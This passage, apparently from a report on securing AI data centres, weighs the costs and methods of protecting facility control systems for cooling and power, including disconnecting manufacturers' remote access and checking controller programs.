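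The US military has gone further with ordinary buildings. DoD CIO's *ZT for OT Activities and Outcomes* explicitly covers facility control systems and power grids. Bush said an earlier attempt failed because the military gave building designers rules written for computers, such as requiring 14-character passwords for thermostats that accept only a four-digit PIN. The Corps then selected the requirements that designers could meet, which cut the list for a low-impact system from about 900 to 150. An AI company could reuse much of this work, but Bush added that the specifications' value depends on how well they are enforced.

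Even US civilian agencies lack the binding OT rules that an industry coalition requested in October. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the coalition made the request after attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Some of its members sell OT security products and would benefit from such rules. For now, the owner of an AI site has to write these requirements into its contracts with builders and service companies.

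### What the protection costs

Suppose the owner spends $2.5 million a year on four engineers, spare controllers, gateways and drills. If a site that cost nearly $5 billion to build loses its value evenly over five years, each hour of complete shutdown wastes about $110,000. The spending would pay for itself if it prevented one day-long shutdown a year, or one three-month closure about every hundred years. No defence prevents every attack, so attacks would have to be more frequent than this for the owner to break even, but cost still seems a weak reason for a large site to do nothing.

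The more persistent objection to cutting the connection is the loss of remote maintenance. Suppose the manufacturer could fix 12 faults a year remotely in an hour each, but a technician's visit takes ten hours. Without the connection, one cooling plant would be out of action for an extra 108 hours a year. If the other plant is independently out of action 1 percent of the time, both would be down together for about one extra hour a year. That would cost the site around $110,000, a reasonable price for closing a route that attackers could use at any time. A site with only one cooling plant would lose cooling for all 108 hours, so it would do better to buy a second plant or keep the manufacturer's technician on site before cutting the connection.

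Some equipment may not work properly without its manufacturer's support. For example, some controller software has to renew its license online. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to work with their suppliers to identify these dependencies and find ways around them. An owner who discovers such a dependency after disconnecting the site has very little bargaining power.

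The easiest measures are testing cut-outs and manual switches, updating the wiring records and rehearsing a restart. They take a few weeks of staff time and are worth doing even without a risk of sabotage, because they also help with ordinary breakdowns. Independent program comparison is harder to justify because it takes skilled people and mostly protects against patient attackers who hide their code. A company with several interchangeable sites might reasonably limit it to the controllers that could destroy equipment. A company that depends on one site for its most important training runs should also check every controller that can stop the cooling or power.
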